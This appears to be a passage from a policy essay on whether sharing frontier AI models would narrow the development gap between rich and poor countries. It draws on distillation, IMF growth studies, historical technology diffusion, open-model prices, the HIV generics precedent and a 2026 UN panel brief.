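A customer that buys access to a frontier model receives the model's outputs. A hospital, for example, might get a translated leaflet or a reading of an X-ray. The developer keeps the chips, the training methods, the records of failed experiments and the staff who understand them, and it can spend the revenue on its next model.

Developers can use each model before anyone else. Anthropic reports that, before it released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, its engineers used the model to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. This is a company's account of its own product, but even if an agreement gave foreign users every model on the day of release, the developer would already have had it for weeks or months.

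This head start could make the development gap grow even while access helps everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leading company improves by 15 points a year and a national laboratory elsewhere by 12. Better AI assistants then raise the company's rate to 20 points and the laboratory's to 15. The company gains more because it has more chips to run experiments and better assistants that it has not released. Access has made the laboratory improve 25 per cent faster, but it now falls behind by 5 points a year instead of 3.

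Three mechanisms work in the other direction. One is distillation, in which engineers train a smaller model to reproduce a stronger model's answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek fine-tuned a version of Alibaba's Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of which R1 had written. The resulting model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. The same Qwen model trained by trial and error, without R1's answers, solved only 47 per cent, even though that training took far more computing power.

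Distillation has limits as a national strategy. A student model rarely outperforms its teacher, and each new generation needs a new teacher. American companies' terms generally forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models, and a company that notices an attempt can close the account. DeepSeek avoided this problem because it owned the teacher model, R1. R1's licence expressly allows others to distil it, so a laboratory in Kenya or Chile could lawfully do so.

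People also learn by using AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved around 15 per cent more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained most. When the assistant unexpectedly went down, agents who had used it for some time still worked faster than they had before its introduction. Some of the benefit can therefore last after access is cut off. However, these agents had become better at customer support, and nothing in their work taught them how to train a model.

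Adapting open weights comes closer to developing a model. A team that teaches a downloaded model a new language has to gather data, run training and test the result, as AI Singapore did with Qwen. Its members could later work on larger models if somebody gives them enough chips and they stay, though many would earn far more in California.

These mechanisms seem to keep good imitators a fairly steady distance behind the frontier. They also help some countries far more than others. Most of the strongest open models come from the companies behind GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen, which are all in China. China is a leading state, with 15 per cent of the world's computing power and many of its AI researchers, so these companies' success does not show that a country without those resources could do the same.

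### What studies of growth and diffusion suggest

In *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund model how AI might affect growth in different countries. Their model of the world economy has countries trading with each other and each sector's productivity responding to AI. For each economy, they take into account how much of its work AI could affect, how ready it is to adopt AI, and how well it can get the necessary data and technology.

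Cerutti and colleagues estimate that AI could boost growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better preparedness and access narrowed the difference in their estimates, but they think these improvements are unlikely to remove it. An earlier IMF study, *Gen-AI* (2024), helps to explain why. It estimated that AI could affect about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies but only 26 per cent in low-income ones, where more people farm or sell goods by hand. If gains were proportional to the share of affected jobs, a low-income country with perfect access and preparation would still gain less than half as much as a rich one.

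This reasoning depends on the jobs people do now. A country with very few doctors might gain more from a medical model than a country with many, because most of its patients would otherwise get no medical advice. A measure based on existing jobs would miss that gain. The IMF results are better evidence that access alone will not equalise incomes than of how large the income gap will be.

Historical evidence gives similar grounds for doubt. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, 2018) covers 25 technologies from the past two centuries, including steamships, electricity and the internet. It plots the use of each technology over time in each country. The curves have roughly the same shape, so countries can be compared by the position of their curves. A curve further to the right means that the technology arrived later, and a lower curve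 means that people used it less intensively once it had arrived.

The delay between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country has shrunk. Steam and motor ships took more than a century on average to arrive, whereas the internet took less than a decade. Poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies, but over the same period the gap in how intensively they used them grew. Comin and Mestieri find that late arrival explains much of the divergence in incomes during the nineteenth century, while lower intensity of use explains the divergence during the twentieth.

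AI has so far followed this pattern. ChatGPT reached most countries within months of its launch in 2022, yet Nigerians use Claude at a small fraction of Singapore's rate. A treaty that cut the delay for new models from four months to zero would give countries earlier access, but the difference in arrival times is already small. It would do little to raise how much people use AI, which depends more on electricity, prices, skills and whether the model works in local languages.

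The comparison with older technologies may be too pessimistic. A country had to import every tractor, while a model can reach anyone with a phone and a connection, who can then use it in everyday language. Intensity of use could therefore rise faster than it did with machinery. The two groups' equal growth rates in Microsoft's data suggest that the poorer countries are at least keeping pace, but half a year is too short to confirm this.

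### Whether markets would spread AI anyway

If AI spreads this quickly without a treaty, a promise to share it might seem redundant. Open models arrive within about six months and cost little to use. For tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro could both always solve, AISI estimates a cost per task of $12.50 with Opus and $0.28 with DeepSeek, based on the developers' advertised prices. Closed models are getting cheaper too. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens for Fable 5 in June and $8 for the better Fable 5.2 in November. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic a commercial success.

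This is a good argument against paying much for general access to chatbots. A supplier that promises poor countries models more than six months old is offering only what they could download anyway, unless it also pays for the hardware. A promise of frontier access mainly lets them use new capabilities about six months earlier, which is worth little to most schools and offices but may be worth a great deal to cyber defenders.

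The argument assumes that companies will keep publishing strong models. China has considered restricting foreign downloads, and American companies keep their best models closed. If publication stopped, a country would start about 8 points behind and fall another 15 behind each year. After one year the gap would be about 23 points, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A promise of access can therefore be worth having as insurance, even while published models make it unnecessary.

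Markets also tend not to serve people who cannot pay, even when the product has become cheap. Combination therapy for HIV came into wide use in rich countries in 1996 at more than $10,000 per patient a year. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for $350. Yet at the end of 2002 only about 50,000 people in Sub-Saharan Africa were receiving treatment. By the end of 2007 the number had passed two million. Cheap generics made that expansion affordable, but it also depended on public money from the Global Fund and the American programme PEPFAR, which governments had set up to pay for drugs, clinics and staff.

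Open weights have cut the price of a capable model to almost nothing, much as generics cut the price of drugs. The remaining costs are electricity, hardware, training and local data. A company also has little reason to test a medical model in a language whose speakers are poor, because it could not recover the expense. Deliberate sharing would therefore add the most if it paid for these things rather than for subscriptions that customers could already afford.

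### The UN panel's case for other routes

The UN scientific panel came to a similar view in a brief it published just before the Bridgetown summit in November 2026. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel said countries can use existing systems, run or adapt open models, or build their own, and should choose based on the problem they want to solve, their resources and their priorities. The panel considered the effect of frontier models on whole economies still uncertain, and recommended narrower systems for particular tasks as a way to gain benefits while building expertise.

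Its most specific advice concerned data. The panel found that data, and the rules for managing it, have the highest reuse value of any investment a country could make but currently attract the least money. A good collection of recorded Wolof speech, for example, would remain useful as better models came out, while chips bought at the same time would soon be out of date. With such data, a country could adapt an open language model on rented computers at modest cost.

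According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, AI systems for specific tasks have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. Countries can also check how well a model works in their own languages by using tests written by or with native speakers. A ministry could use the same tests on a foreign model, an adapted one and its own, so they would be useful whichever it chose.

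The advice suits low-income countries whose most urgent problems are modest and local. A model can recognise cassava disease from a photograph without being able to prove theorems. But general models can overtake specialised ones. In 2023 the financial company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model that it had trained largely on financial documents. Within months, researchers found that GPT-4, a general model, did better on several financial tests. A government that spends heavily on a narrow model runs the same risk, which is another reason to spend the money on data and tests that it can reuse.

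The panel also suggested that countries taking these routes could avoid many of AI's risks. They could avoid some, such as a public service failing because a foreign supplier withdrew its model, but they would still be exposed to attacks. A criminal can use a powerful model against a bank in a country that has never adopted one, and a narrow crop-disease model would not help the bank defend itself. States therefore still have reason to ask for access to the best defensive tools, or for help from someone who has that access.

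Another criticism concerns who owns the infrastructure. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) responds to the panel's July report, which warned about a few companies' power while encouraging the rapid spread of AI. McNeil argues that poorer countries would need private investment from those same companies to follow this advice, and so would become more dependent on them. The November brief partly addresses this by recommending open models and local data, which a country can keep. The brief is more open to his criticism on rented computing, since the provider will often be an American or Chinese cloud company that can raise the price or end the contract.

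Leading states could also misuse the brief. To justify refusing access, a government could cite the panel's view that poor countries don't need frontier models, while its own companies and security agencies kept using them. The panel called frontier models one option among several and left the choice to each country. A state that chooses a cheaper option because it suits its needs is in a different position from one that has to use it because a supplier refused it access to frontier models.
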